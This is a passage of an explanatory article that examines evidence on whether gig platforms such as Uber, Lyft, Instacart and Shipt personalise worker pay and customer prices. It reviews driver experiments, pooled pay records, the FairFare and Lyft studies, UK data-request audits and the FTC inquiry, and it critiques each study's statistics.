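The theory is plausible because the platforms have the data to do this and would profit from it, but that does not show that they do it. An Uber spokesman said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company "does not personalize fares for drivers or riders". Personalising pay also has a drawback, since an offer slightly below what a driver will accept leaves a passenger waiting while the app finds another driver.

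If Dubal is right, different drivers should get different offers for the same trip. The low offers should also keep going to the same drivers, the ones who have accepted low offers before.

### Seven drivers at one table

The first part of that prediction is easier to test. In *The Game is Rigged*, Moore (2024) dates the most widely seen attempt to autumn 2024. More Perfect Union, a non-profit labour news organisation, rented a space in West Hollywood, California, and worked with The Rideshare Guy, a site for gig drivers. Seven drivers opened the Uber app, put their phones on a table and wrote down the offers that came in for about 45 minutes. They then did the same with Lyft for about 15 minutes.

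| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Rides offered to more than one driver | 46 | 32 |
| Rides with unequal offers | 29 (63%) | 31 (97%) |
| Average gap when offers differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

For Lyft, the average measures the gap between the highest and lowest offers. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* mentions Lyft differences of up to $3 or $4 when bonuses were included.

All seven drivers were in the same place, the organisers controlled for promotions, and the drivers kept refreshing their apps to avoid comparing old prices. These steps rule out some obvious explanations for the differences. Unlike the 2015 researchers, the drivers used real accounts with real histories, and they could test the driver side of the app, which Uber's agreement had closed to the researchers. Other drivers have done the same experiment with both apps and found similar differences, according to the San Francisco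 Public Press.

Sergio Avedian of The Rideshare Guy, who helped run the test, argued that even a penny matters when Uber carries out 2.7 billion trips a quarter. A penny on each trip would come to $27 million. However, a gap between two offers saves Uber money only if the driver who accepts gets less than Uber would otherwise have paid, and the test did not record whether this happened.

#### Other reasons for a gap

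One possible explanation for the fare gaps is the phones' reported position. Uber pays a driver partly for the journey to the passenger, and it tells drivers that the request with the longest pickup in an area will get a higher fare. According to Uber, phones on the same table can report locations up to 32 feet apart. At New York's 2015 rate of $2.15 a mile, that distance is worth about a penny. A small error could matter more if it put a phone on the wrong side of the road and added a turn to the route. At the old rates for New York and Austin (40 and 18 cents a minute), 12 cents covers 18 to 40 seconds of driving, so Uber's gaps are about the size that positioning errors could produce. Lyft's average gap of $1.54 would cover roughly four to eight and a half minutes at the same rates, which is hard to explain by positioning errors between phones on one table.

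Timing could also make two drivers' offers differ. If the apps recalculated fares every few seconds and the offers did not arrive together, one driver could see the price before a change and the other the price after it. Refreshing the apps makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The companies may also have been running random price tests, in which software gives different people different offers to see how they respond. These tests would produce unequal pay for the same work, which drivers might reasonably resent, but the software would have chosen who got less at random, not because of anything about the individual driver.

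An apparent manipulation may also be a system error. In February 2026 The Rideshare Guy described a Boston driver who tried to accept a job on Trip Radar, the feature that shows one trip to several drivers, and found that it was gone. The app then offered him the same trip again as an "Exclusive" for $8.84, nearly 23% less than before. It looked like a deliberate second attempt at a lower price. Yang (2026) reported in *Uber admits system error caused prices to drop for the same trip* that Uber's chief product officer, Sachin Kansal, called it a glitch and promised to fix it. Outsiders have only the company's word and some screenshots to go on, whereas in 2015 the researchers had their own logs, which supported Uber's explanation.

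The gaps between Uber drivers' offers point towards random variation. When two drivers got different offers, the gap averaged 7 cents, and when more than three did, it averaged 15 cents. The highest and lowest of several random numbers are nearly always further apart than two random numbers are, so random variation would also produce what Gardner presents as the gap expanding. If the offers varied randomly along a bell curve, the expected gap would be 1.8 times as large among four drivers as between two, and 2.4 times as large among seven. The observed ratio was 2.1.

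#### How often would one driver have to lose?

Gardner does not report which driver received the lowest offer on each ride, the detail that matters most for Dubal's thesis. If the lowest offer went to different drivers at random, the drivers had found unequal pay but no sign that it was personalized. If the same driver kept receiving it, that pattern would need an explanation.

Suppose that chance alone picked the lowest of seven offers on each of Uber's 29 unequal rides. Each driver would then have a 1 in 7 chance every time and could expect to be lowest about four times. The probability that a given driver is lowest at least k times is

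P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(29, j) (1/7)^j (6/7)^(29−j), summed from j = k to 29.

Researchers usually call a result significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A driver who was lowest in 8 of the 29 rides would just meet that threshold, at 4.6%. But nobody named a suspect driver beforehand, so anyone reading the results would look for whichever of the seven had done worst. This makes a striking result more likely to turn up by chance, because any of the seven drivers could produce it. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the probability by seven.

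| Times lowest, out of 29 | Chance for one named driver | After correcting for seven drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.6% | 32% |
| 9 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

So one driver would have to be lowest in at least 10 of the 29 rides before chance became an implausible explanation. For Lyft's 31 unequal rides, the threshold is 11.

This assumes that all seven drivers saw every ride, that exactly one got the lowest offer each time, and that the outcome of one ride did not affect the next. The first assumption is doubtful, since Gardner gives a separate average for cases where two drivers' offers differed. If every ride had gone to just two of the seven, each driver would have seen about eight of the 29 and would have had to get the lower offer on all eight. Anyone repeating the test should record who saw each ride as well as what it paid.

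A session of this length would also often miss a real effect. If Uber's software gave one driver the lowest offer twice as often as chance would, she would reach ten only about 30% of the time. A driver might also reach ten for reasons other than her history. Her phone's location reading might have been off in the same direction all afternoon, or Uber might have assigned her at random to a low-paying group and kept her there. Volunteers found an arrangement much like this random grouping at a grocery app a year later.

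### Instacart's price groups

Instacart is a US app for ordering groceries, which gig workers collect from the shelves. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test with Instacart's customers rather than its workers. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, ran the test in September 2025 with More Perfect Union and Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation. Researchers guided shoppers over a video call as they selected the same store in the app and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. The shoppers chose pickup where they could, so that delivery would not affect the price, then took screenshots and stopped before paying. One group did this together in a conference room, to rule out location as an explanation for price differences, and their results looked no different from the rest.

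The organisers collected data from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions. Some volunteers had picked the wrong size of cereal box or missed items in their screenshots, mistakes that a script would not have made.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. The highest and lowest prices for those items differed by 13% on average, and basket totals varied by about 7%. At a Target store in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all the volunteers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. The basket would have cost $81.24 in the cheapest group and $86.78 in the most expensive.

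Groundwork and its partners then checked whether shoppers' characteristics predicted their prices. The drivers had not made a comparable check. Groundwork and its partners compared groups by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, first separately and then together in a regression. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. This is only moderate evidence that the prices were not personalised, because the volunteers were few and not representative, the organisers had information on past Instacart use only for the Target tests, and Instacart has information about its customers that the surveys did not cover.

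However, Instacart's explanation fits the pattern. It said the prices came from short-term A/B tests, in which software randomly assigns customers to groups by product category and store location and shows each group a different price. Retailers use the results to learn how sensitive shoppers in general are to an item's price. Instacart denied using personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices. It also objected, with more reason, to the estimate that the variation could cost a family $1,200 a year. That figure is 7% of a year's groceries, so it assumes a household pays the extra on every shop, when random assignment would sometimes give it the lower price.

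The prices were nonetheless covert. Instacart's own marketing told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Some of the variation did not affect what people paid. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. As in a nudge, only the presentation differed, and it may have been false.

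The investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests and conceded that the tests had left people questioning the prices they saw. Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. It had already told the investigators that brands may use behavioural data to decide on promotions and discounts.

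### The same test on Uber and Lyft passengers

Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) applied the method to ride-hailing. That spring, 174 volunteers priced rides on 30 routes in 17 states, generally within six minutes of one another. On every route, the prices fell into at least two groups 5% or more apart, and the median difference between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4%.

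Fares are much harder to compare than grocery prices because they change by the second. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues that the volunteers were pricing different trips, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers had changed between requests. Screenshots record the time only to the minute, and Uber holds each quoted fare for a while, so two screenshots from the same minute may show fares from different moments. Uber also says that over 80% of the undiscounted fares it could examine were within 5% of the median for their route.

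Consumer Reports' best evidence comes from people who recorded their fares in the same minute. At 8:26 one evening, 37 volunteers priced a five-mile Lyft ride across Atlanta. Before discounts, one set of riders saw $12.92 or $12.94 and another saw $14.99. Prices that drift with the market should vary more than that, which suggests that Lyft's software was assigning each rider one of two fares. But a single price update halfway through the minute would also split the volunteers into two groups, much as the five-minute updates did in Chen and colleagues' audit.

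Discounts widened the price range, so that the same Atlanta ride cost between $2.28 and $14.99. Both companies acknowledge using personal data to decide who gets promotions. They deny using it to set base fares, and Consumer Reports does not claim that they do. Drivers are also paid a fare and sometimes a bonus, so researchers who test only the total may mistake a personalised bonus for a personalised fare.

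Both companies also suggested that dozens of people checking one route had looked like a rush of demand and raised the price. Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the 2015 audit, did not believe that a few dozen people could have that effect on the routes tested. The audit's calibration had found no such effect with 43 accounts at one spot, although the software it tested is now more than a decade old. Consumer Reports could have settled the question with a similar trial run.

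Consumer Reports had given Uber anonymised data, and on 25 June Uber wrote that it had used the data to re-identify the volunteers and had found three errors. Two people had entered a wrong address, and another had priced advance bookings, which usually cost more. Correcting these errors lowered the median difference from 49.8% to 42.4%. That is a large change for three people out of 174, and it supports Uber's complaint that comparing extremes gives too much weight to outliers. The re-identification also shows that a platform can work out who took part in a test, at least afterwards.

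Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts for the same trips in Portland, Oregon. Volunteers kept requesting rides until the app paired them with drivers from a local union. Excluding city and airport fees, one driver, Mohamed Drissi, received $66.73 for six trips and Uber kept $58.41. Across the tests, the companies took between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber says its average share is around 20% after deducting the cost of insurance. It also pointed out that the drivers were only a few feet from their passengers, so they earned almost nothing for the pickup and Uber's share looked larger than usual. The same objection applies to any test that gathers drivers in one room to keep their location constant.

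### Testing for personalised pay

None of these tests has shown whether personalised pay explains the unequal offers. To show that, an investigator needs to link drivers' offers to what the platform knows about them, and rule out that both depend on something else. Drivers could swap phones between rounds and repeat the session on several days, which would show whether the low offers go to particular accounts or particular seats. They could also bring their acceptance records to see whether the drivers who accept the largest share of offers get the lowest ones.

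A better test would be an experiment in which organisers ask a random half of a group of drivers to accept low-paying trips for a few weeks and the other half to refuse them. They could then put all the drivers' phones on one table and compare the offers. If the drivers who accepted low-paying trips received lower offers for the same rides, their behaviour would be the likely cause. The grocery volunteers gave up about an hour, but these drivers would have to take badly paid work or turn down work they needed, and those who refused too many trips might lose status or access to the app.

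A regulator can instead ask the company. In July Consumer Reports (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Uber's and Lyft's pricing, with a petition carrying 32,330 signatures. On 28 October the FTC (2026) opened a wider inquiry into personalised prices and pay, sending orders to nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart. *FTC to probe airlines, gig worker firms over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said people deserved to know whether firms use personal data to find the lowest pay an individual worker will accept.

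The FTC has ordered each company to disclose the inputs, tools and procedures behind its offers. According to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, the agency names phone usage and a driver's history of accepting earlier offers as information that may affect new ones. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, and the FTC can ask a federal court to compel an answer. The orders are part of a market study and contain no allegations of lawbreaking. The agency has not announced when it will release its findings.

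## Workers' pooled pay records in the United States

Workers can gather some of the evidence without waiting for the FTC, because they already have records of what they earned. If an Uber driver's pay per mile drops, the cause may be weak demand, a run of long highway trips, a new pay formula or something the software has inferred about her. She can't tell which from her own records alone, because they cover only one driver. With records from hundreds of drivers, an analyst can compare similar trips at similar times and see whether pay fell for everyone, in one city or only for certain drivers.

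### The Shipt Calculator

Shipt, a grocery delivery company that Target bought in 2017, uses contractors to shop for its customers. Until 2020 it paid them $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. That spring it began testing a new formula, which workers called V2. Shipt said V2 would be fairer and took account of the order's value, the distance driven and the time needed in the store. It did not publish the formula, and many workers reported earning less.

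Organisers working with Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports worker campaigns, began collecting screenshots of Shipt shoppers' job histories and typing each order into a spreadsheet, because the app could not export them. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe a tool that automated this work. Workers texted in their screenshots, and text-recognition software extracted each order's value, pay, tip and delivery date. Anyone who had sent at least ten orders could text PAY to learn how many of them Shipt had paid under the new formula, and what the old one would have paid.

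Because Shipt had published the old formula, Calacci and Pentland could apply it to every order. If the actual pay differed from what the old formula gave, they classed the order as V2. In one example, a shopper received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55. The old formula gives $5 plus 7.5% of $187.55, or $19.07, so she received $5.07 less under the new one. This method needs no comparison group, since both figures refer to the same order.

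By October 2020, 201 workers had submitted records of 5,684 orders. Calacci and Pentland dropped workers with fewer than ten orders and records that looked like reading errors, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The average worker earned 57 cents more per order under V2 than the old formula would have paid. But 41% of the workers earned less, half of them by at least 10%, while almost a third gained. Drew Ambrogi of Coworker.org told Gizmodo that a change that cuts pay for 40% of people is not a pay raise, regardless of the average.

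The same workers tended to lose pay week after week, so a few unlucky orders do not explain the cuts. Calacci and Pentland could not tell why these workers lost pay, because they knew only what people earned and where they worked, and they found no pattern by state. Some shoppers may have favoured expensive orders that took little effort. A formula based on effort would cut their pay without using any data about them as individuals.

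The screenshots also showed that Shipt had introduced the change unevenly. Some workers had V2 orders as early as February, others were still on the old formula in mid-October, and a few went back and forth. The app did not tell workers which formula applied, so they could find out only by doing the arithmetic themselves.

The 41% figure is harder to apply to Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. A random sample of 140 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, but these workers volunteered, and those whose pay had just fallen had more reason to send in screenshots. If workers who lost money were twice as likely to take part as the others, a true figure of 26% would show up as 41%. Coworker.org still titled its account *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. The study is solid evidence that V2 cut some workers' pay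 while raising the average, but not of how many workers lost pay.

Calacci and Pentland's estimates of hourly pay are rougher. They counted a shift as the time from a worker's first delivery of the day to the last, though workers may have spent some of that time on breaks or on jobs for other apps. By this measure, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips, which averaged about $10 an order.

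### FairFare and the take rate

Dana Calacci later built a similar tool for ride-hail drivers with colleagues from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a Princeton-based project that studies how platforms manage workers. The tool came out of work with a Colorado union that was trying to pass a transparency law. The union's first bill had failed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had believed the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. In the Observatory's memo *Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues ask for more data about how platforms affect workers.

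*FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union and the researchers chose what to measure. Members first wanted to investigate bonus offers, which they suspected Uber of making hard to complete. But offers disappear within seconds, often while the driver is on the road, and taking screenshots would have been laborious and dangerous. The union and the researchers settled on the take rate, and to calculate it they needed the passenger's price as well as the driver's pay. The researchers proposed putting a code in each car for passengers to scan, but drivers feared that passengers would complain and Uber would remove the drivers from the app.

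The solution was Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payroll data. A driver opens the FairFare website, consents to share data and links her Uber account. Argyle then collects her entire trip history, including what passengers paid, and adds new trips daily. The researchers checked the figures by taking rides with a colleague who drove for Uber. They left out Lyft because Argyle's Lyft records did not include passenger prices. For each ride, they calculated:

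Take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tips) × 100

Forty-five Colorado drivers contributed records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride. Drivers' base pay averaged $13.60, tips $2.82 and Uber's fee $7.44, and the average take rate was 30%.

This figure depends heavily on the definition. If the $24.71 includes the tip, as the formula implies, the driver's base pay was 62% of the fare, and counting everything else as Uber's share would give 38%. The gap between definitions can be much wider. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a group that campaigns for workers' rights, reproduces Uber pay statements that list 17% as the company's share, 45% as the driver's, and 38% as going to neither. Uber could call this a take rate of 17%, while a critic could count everything the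 driver didn't receive and call it 55%. Calacci and colleagues also removed rides on which Uber's fee was negative, such as heavily discounted ones, which raises their average.

Drivers may have gained more from surge prices than the increase in their base pay. Passengers paid $5.93 more for surge rides than for the average ride. Uber's fee was $2.94 higher, and drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. Another $2.25 of the difference does not appear under fees, base pay or tips. It may include surge bonuses to drivers, which the researchers left out of the calculation.

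The pooled records contradicted some of what drivers believed. Before seeing their results, drivers estimated that Uber took 55% of their fares, but the actual figure for those surveyed was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Among the Colorado drivers, Uber's take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. That decline fits poorly with the usual account that Uber's share rose under dynamic pay. In a July update, NELP put the take rate at 42%, up from 32% before upfront pricing, and a report covered by the San Francisco Public Press put it at 40% by late 2023.

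Different definitions may explain part of this disagreement, and so may which drivers were included. The union recruited drivers through its email list, a WhatsApp group and visits to the local airport. Drivers supplied their old records when they joined, so the earliest trips come only from those who were still in the job years later and exclude anyone who had quit because of low pay. More drivers joined from across the country after a news organisation publicised the tool, and Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* later reported over 800 drivers and 800,000 rides. A larger sample makes the averages more precise but does not correct for who chooses to join.

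Colorado's governor signed the union's second bill in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hail companies to show drivers, on one screen, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The two organisers interviewed by Calacci and colleagues believed that FairFare had helped, although the researchers could not trace any wording in the law to their data. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, they more cautiously credit the tool with influencing state-level advocacy, whereas the earlier version mentioned the bill's language and passage. The most useful evidence in the negotiations was apparently individual rides on which Uber had taken 80% or more, rather than the average.

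### Comparing markets that switched with markets that had not

If Uber's take rate rises after it introduces dynamic pay, the cause may instead be a change in fuel prices, insurance costs or demand. Researchers can account for these other changes by comparing markets if Uber introduces dynamic pay in some before others.

Suppose pay for a typical five-mile trip falls from $10 to $9 in a city that switched in March, and from $9.50 to $9.20 over the same months in a similar city that would not switch until September. The second city's 30-cent drop is an estimate of what would have happened in the first city without the switch, so the switch accounts for the other 70 cents of the first city's drop. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. When many cities switch at different dates, researchers compare each group that switched together with cities that have yet to switch.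 Cities that switched earlier are poor comparisons because the switch may still be changing pay there.

The method assumes that pay in the two cities would have moved in parallel without the switch. Researchers can check whether pay moved in parallel before the switch, but the company chooses the order in which cities switch, and it may have started with cities where something was already changing. Researchers also need the dates of the switches, which Uber does not publish in detail, and Uber says that it may test pricing in ways it does not describe. Calacci and colleagues therefore could not separate trips under the old commission from trips under dynamic pay. An analyst with the old rate card could adapt the Shipt method and look in each driver's records for the week when her pay stopped matching the card.

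A perfect comparison of this kind would measure how dynamic pay affected the average driver, and could show whether pay for similar trips became more unequal after the switch. It still could not show whether the new formula was personalised.

### Lyft's guarantee and disclosure policy

In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week after external fees, with a top-up if they fell short. It also began showing drivers the passenger's payment, the external fees, Lyft's share and their own earnings for each ride. Because external fees are deducted first, the guarantee is less than 70% of the full payment. If a passenger pays $30 and $6 goes on external fees, the guarantee is worth $16.80, or 56% of what the passenger paid.

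The policy reached Lyft's major markets three months before the rest of the country. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* used this delay to compare Los Angeles with two neighbouring markets, using Lyft's records of about 47 million rides. The records cover every driver in the area, which avoids the bias that can arise when drivers volunteer their data. Lyft did not fund the research, but some results about demand remain confidential.

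The policy covered drivers once they completed a trip in Los Angeles, and then applied wherever they drove. Of the 75,482 drivers in the study, 45,205 became covered during the three months. Busy drivers were more likely to end up in Los Angeles, which complicates the comparison between covered and uncovered drivers. The researchers adjusted for drivers' earlier activity and tried four ways of making the groups more alike.

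| Comparison | Drivers | Increase in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Covered and not-yet-covered drivers who worked in or near Los Angeles | 55,219 | 33.3% |
| Drivers just inside and just outside the market's border | 9,040 | 19.4% |
| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | 21.7% |
| The same drivers a year earlier, if they had worked only in Los Angeles before the policy | 1,335 | 8.6% |

The lowest estimate is the most believable. In the broadest comparison, a driver counts as covered starting in a week when she must have worked, while drivers in the comparison group may not have worked that week. That alone would make the policy seem to increase hours. This problem affects the drivers in the last row less because they had little control over when the policy reached them. However, 2023 and 2024 may have differed in ways that the adjustment for demand missed.

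The study measures "hours" from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger, because Lyft's data did not show when drivers were waiting for work. A driver who spent the same time logged on but waited less would appear to have worked more. The study also reports that hourly earnings rose by at least 18%, but it counts weeks without any driving as zero earnings per hour, so part of that rise may come from people driving in more weeks.

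The study's claim that the guarantee and the disclosure had separate effects is weaker still, because every covered driver got both at once. To separate them, the researchers isolated 7,232 drivers who had already received over 70% in every week before the policy. Their hours rose by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for everyone else. The researchers reason that the guarantee gave the first group no extra money, so the disclosure must have caused their increase.

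But a guarantee can matter to a driver who has never needed it, because it protects her against a future bad week. The study finds that drivers with steadier earnings responded more strongly, and suggests that they valued this reassurance. The two groups may also differ in other ways, and the 30.7% comes from the broadest of the four comparisons, which carries the same risk of overstatement. A test that separated the two effects would give some drivers only the disclosure and others only the guarantee.

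Covered drivers also did a larger share of their trips at peak times and in busy areas, and cancelled slightly more often. They may have used the new information to choose better work. The guarantee could have had a similar effect by making them more willing to drive for Lyft when other apps were also busy.

### Past refusals and later pay

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), Dubal argues that platforms learn the lowest pay each driver will accept. If so, drivers who refuse low-paying trips should later get better offers. Pooled records seem well suited to testing this. An analyst could compare trips of the same length, time and place to check whether pay rises with the share of offers the driver refused in previous weeks.

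Pay records contain only the trips that drivers accepted. Suppose the app offers two drivers the same four trips at $6, $8, $10 and $12. One driver accepts them all and averages $9. The other refuses anything under $10 and averages $11. The records would show the choosier driver earning $2 more per trip, as the theory predicts, although the app treated both drivers identically. A driver may also refuse many trips because her offers are poor, which would hide any reward for refusing.

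Researchers could reduce the problem by looking at drivers who were choosy for a while and then went back to accepting everything, because their pay records from then on include every offer. If the software had been offering these drivers more because they often refused, their pay should stay above that of similar drivers nearby until the software adjusted. The test needs each driver's acceptance rate as well as her pay, and enough drivers who changed their habits.

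Official data don't fill the gap. Chicago publishes details of ride-hail trips, but Calacci and colleagues point out that such releases cannot be linked to individual drivers. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a city survey in which drivers reported their own earnings. Hourly pay differed by race, health insurance, experience and working hours, but the study could not separate discrimination from other causes, such as when and where people drove. Even the Lyft study had data only on accepted trips. British drivers have obtained detailed trip records through legal requests, so researchers there don't need a service like Argyle.

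Some drivers already use third-party apps such as Mystro and Maxymo to filter trips, and an app that declines a trip for a driver has to read the offer first. If enough drivers agreed to pool logs of these offers, researchers could compare what the platform offered different people, including the trips they refused.

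## The British study built on drivers' data requests

British drivers can get their trip records from Uber by making data subject access requests. The responses can go back years and include figures the app no longer shows, such as what the passenger paid. Each response covers only one driver, so researchers have to pool many of them.

Data from even a few workers can be hard to get. *Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests* (Perrig, 2023) covers food couriers in western Switzerland. Perrig, who had worked as a food courier for six months, told ten couriers that they could request their data. Six did, and four received files and shared them. A typical response had two files: a profile with the courier's ratings, number of trips and average trip time, and a log of the time and place of each stage of each delivery.

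Some of these fields affected couriers' work, because platforms let couriers with the fastest deliveries or the best ratings book shifts a couple of hours before everyone else. Some couriers tapped "arrived at restaurant" while they were still at the corner, to lower their average time. But Perrig could not tell from the files what the software did with the data. The profile listed the courier's language, presumably so that the app could display it, but the software that assigned orders may also have used it. Perrig also could not tell whether the files were complete. Uber Eats left some data out of its early responses and included it in later ones.

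Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit run by the former Uber driver James Farrar, has made such requests on a much larger scale. Perrig describes a 2023 report in which the organisation used couriers' tracking data to argue that the delivery company Just Eat was dismissing people automatically. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with the organisation for two years and used data requested by 258 Uber drivers to audit more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024. They knew of only one earlier audit of this kind and size, a German project on credit scores.

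### Turning 258 responses into one dataset

Each driver signed an affidavit allowing Worker Info Exchange to request and receive the data on the driver's behalf, for advocacy and research. Getting platforms to respond often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The study uses responses that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024.

A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. The Oxford researchers worked out what the columns meant using Uber's own guide to the files, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with the drivers. Because the files showed years of people's movements, the software that first cleaned them ran on one laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, and only a senior member of staff could use that laptop. The software removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's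 ID with a code before the researchers received the combined data. The driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace the code back to a person, but the researchers could not.

Fifteen drivers also attended a workshop on what to measure. They wanted to know what share of the fare Uber was keeping, and wanted hourly pay to include waiting time. One graph showed pay both with and without waiting time, and drivers called the line that included it "the real line".

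To calculate Uber's share, Binns and colleagues had to know which payment went with which trip. Uber listed trips and payments in separate files, with no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched each payment to the trip with the corresponding timestamp. They report no error rate, but the older records give good reason to trust the matching. Until February 2022, the payments file also listed Uber's commission on each trip. Mismatches would have made the commission a varying percentage of the fare, but it always came to the advertised rate, which was first 20% and later 25%.

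In February 2022 the commission charges disappeared from Uber's records, and the "original fare" column stopped showing what the passenger had paid. Uber was changing its payment arrangements after losing a UK Supreme Court case about drivers' rights. Passengers now paid Uber directly instead of the driver, so Uber said that a service fee charged to the driver no longer made sense. Drivers and customers confirmed to the researchers that the column went back to showing the passenger's fare in February 2023.

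That left a year-long gap just before the change the researchers most wanted to study, dynamic pay, which Uber announced in London in February 2023. Uber published no dates for the wider rollout, but drivers and Worker Info Exchange say it had reached the rest of the country by that summer. The study can therefore compare Uber's share in early 2022 with its share in 2023, but cannot show when the share changed in between. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit, says that Uber made its British commission variable in 2022. If that is right, commission was already variable for part of the year that the study treats as being before the change.

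### Hourly pay and waiting time

The Supreme Court had upheld a tribunal's view that an Uber driver is working whenever she is logged on and available. Uber still pays only for the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both ways, dividing each week's payments, minus charges, by the hours worked. These are the averages after inflation:

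| Hours counted | Year before February 2023 | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged on and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The drivers paid for fuel, insurance and their vehicles out of these sums. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that many earned less than the minimum wage after these costs, but the study has no data on what drivers spent. The study adjusts for inflation using the Retail Prices Index, which usually shows higher inflation than Britain's main measure, so the fall would look somewhat smaller using the main measure.

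Pay seems to have fallen mainly because drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Dividing the first row of the table by the second gives the approximate share of logged-on time that drivers spent on jobs, which was 60% in the first year and 53% in the second. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have dropped to about £21.50 instead of £19.06. Extra waiting therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall, and lower pay for time on a job accounts for the rest. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

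Dynamic pay may not have caused the extra waiting. Drivers at the workshop blamed a recruitment drive that they thought had put 10,000 new drivers on the road, and Uber could have recruited just as many under the old commission.

The average across all drivers can also change because different people are driving, so Binns and colleagues looked separately at 114 drivers who had records for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 93 earned less per hour in the second year and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, although the group's drop was £1.45 and the overall drop was £3.14. Their claim could still be right if the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation, which the paper doesn't make clear. In that case, the group's real loss was more than £1.45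 an hour, and more than 93 of them may have been worse off in real terms.

Drivers who joined after the change earned more than those who had stayed, which raised the average for the second year. TaxiPoint reports that the drivers who gained were mainly newer or part-time. But the study found no clear difference in hours or years of experience between those who gained and those who lost among the 114 drivers.

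Binns and colleagues also conclude that pay became more unequal. They divided the 114 drivers into those who earned less after the change and those who earned the same or more, and plotted each group's pay by month. The two groups earned similar amounts until February 2023, then diverged, and converged somewhat towards the end of 2024. Some gap was bound to appear, because the researchers had sorted the drivers by how their pay changed. But if those changes were only random fluctuations, the group that later did better should have started out earning less than the other. The two groups started roughly level, which is some evidence that the spread of pay did widen. Comparing the spread across all 114 drivers before and after the change would have been a more direct test.

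### Uber's share of the fare

Under the old system, Uber's take rate was 25% on every trip. Since February 2023, it has ranged from below zero, when the driver's pay exceeds the passenger's fare, to more than 50%. The mean has stayed at 25%, but the median has risen to 29%.

A few outlying trips can make the mean and median differ in this way. Suppose Uber takes 45%, 35%, 29% and 26% of four fares and loses 10% on the fifth. The mean is 25%, but on four of the five trips the driver gives up more than under the old commission.

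The paper describes the 29% in one place as a median per driver, but it also finds that 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more of their fares. If the median driver kept only 71%, almost no drivers could have averaged between 71% and 75%. The 29% is therefore more likely to be a median per trip.

The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) and the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* both report that Uber's share rose from 25% to 29%, but neither mentions that the second figure is a median. Uber told the BBC that its share, averaged over the week, had "remained stable for several years". The study's mean is consistent with Uber's statement, but a reader of either summary would think that Uber or the study must be wrong.

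#### How a stable average can mislead

This kind of mean gives every trip the same weight, whatever the fare. Suppose Uber keeps 5% of a £10 fare and 45% of a £40 fare. Its average rate is still 25%, but it keeps 50p of the first fare and £18 of the second. That is £18.50 of the £50 total, or 37%, compared with the £12.50 it would have kept at a flat 25%.

Binns and colleagues found such a pattern, with Uber taking a larger percentage of higher fares. They also estimated how much of the fares Uber had left after paying the driver, per hour the driver spent on a job. This surplus rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber also has to pay for insurance, staff and its other expenses out of this surplus, so it isn't profit.

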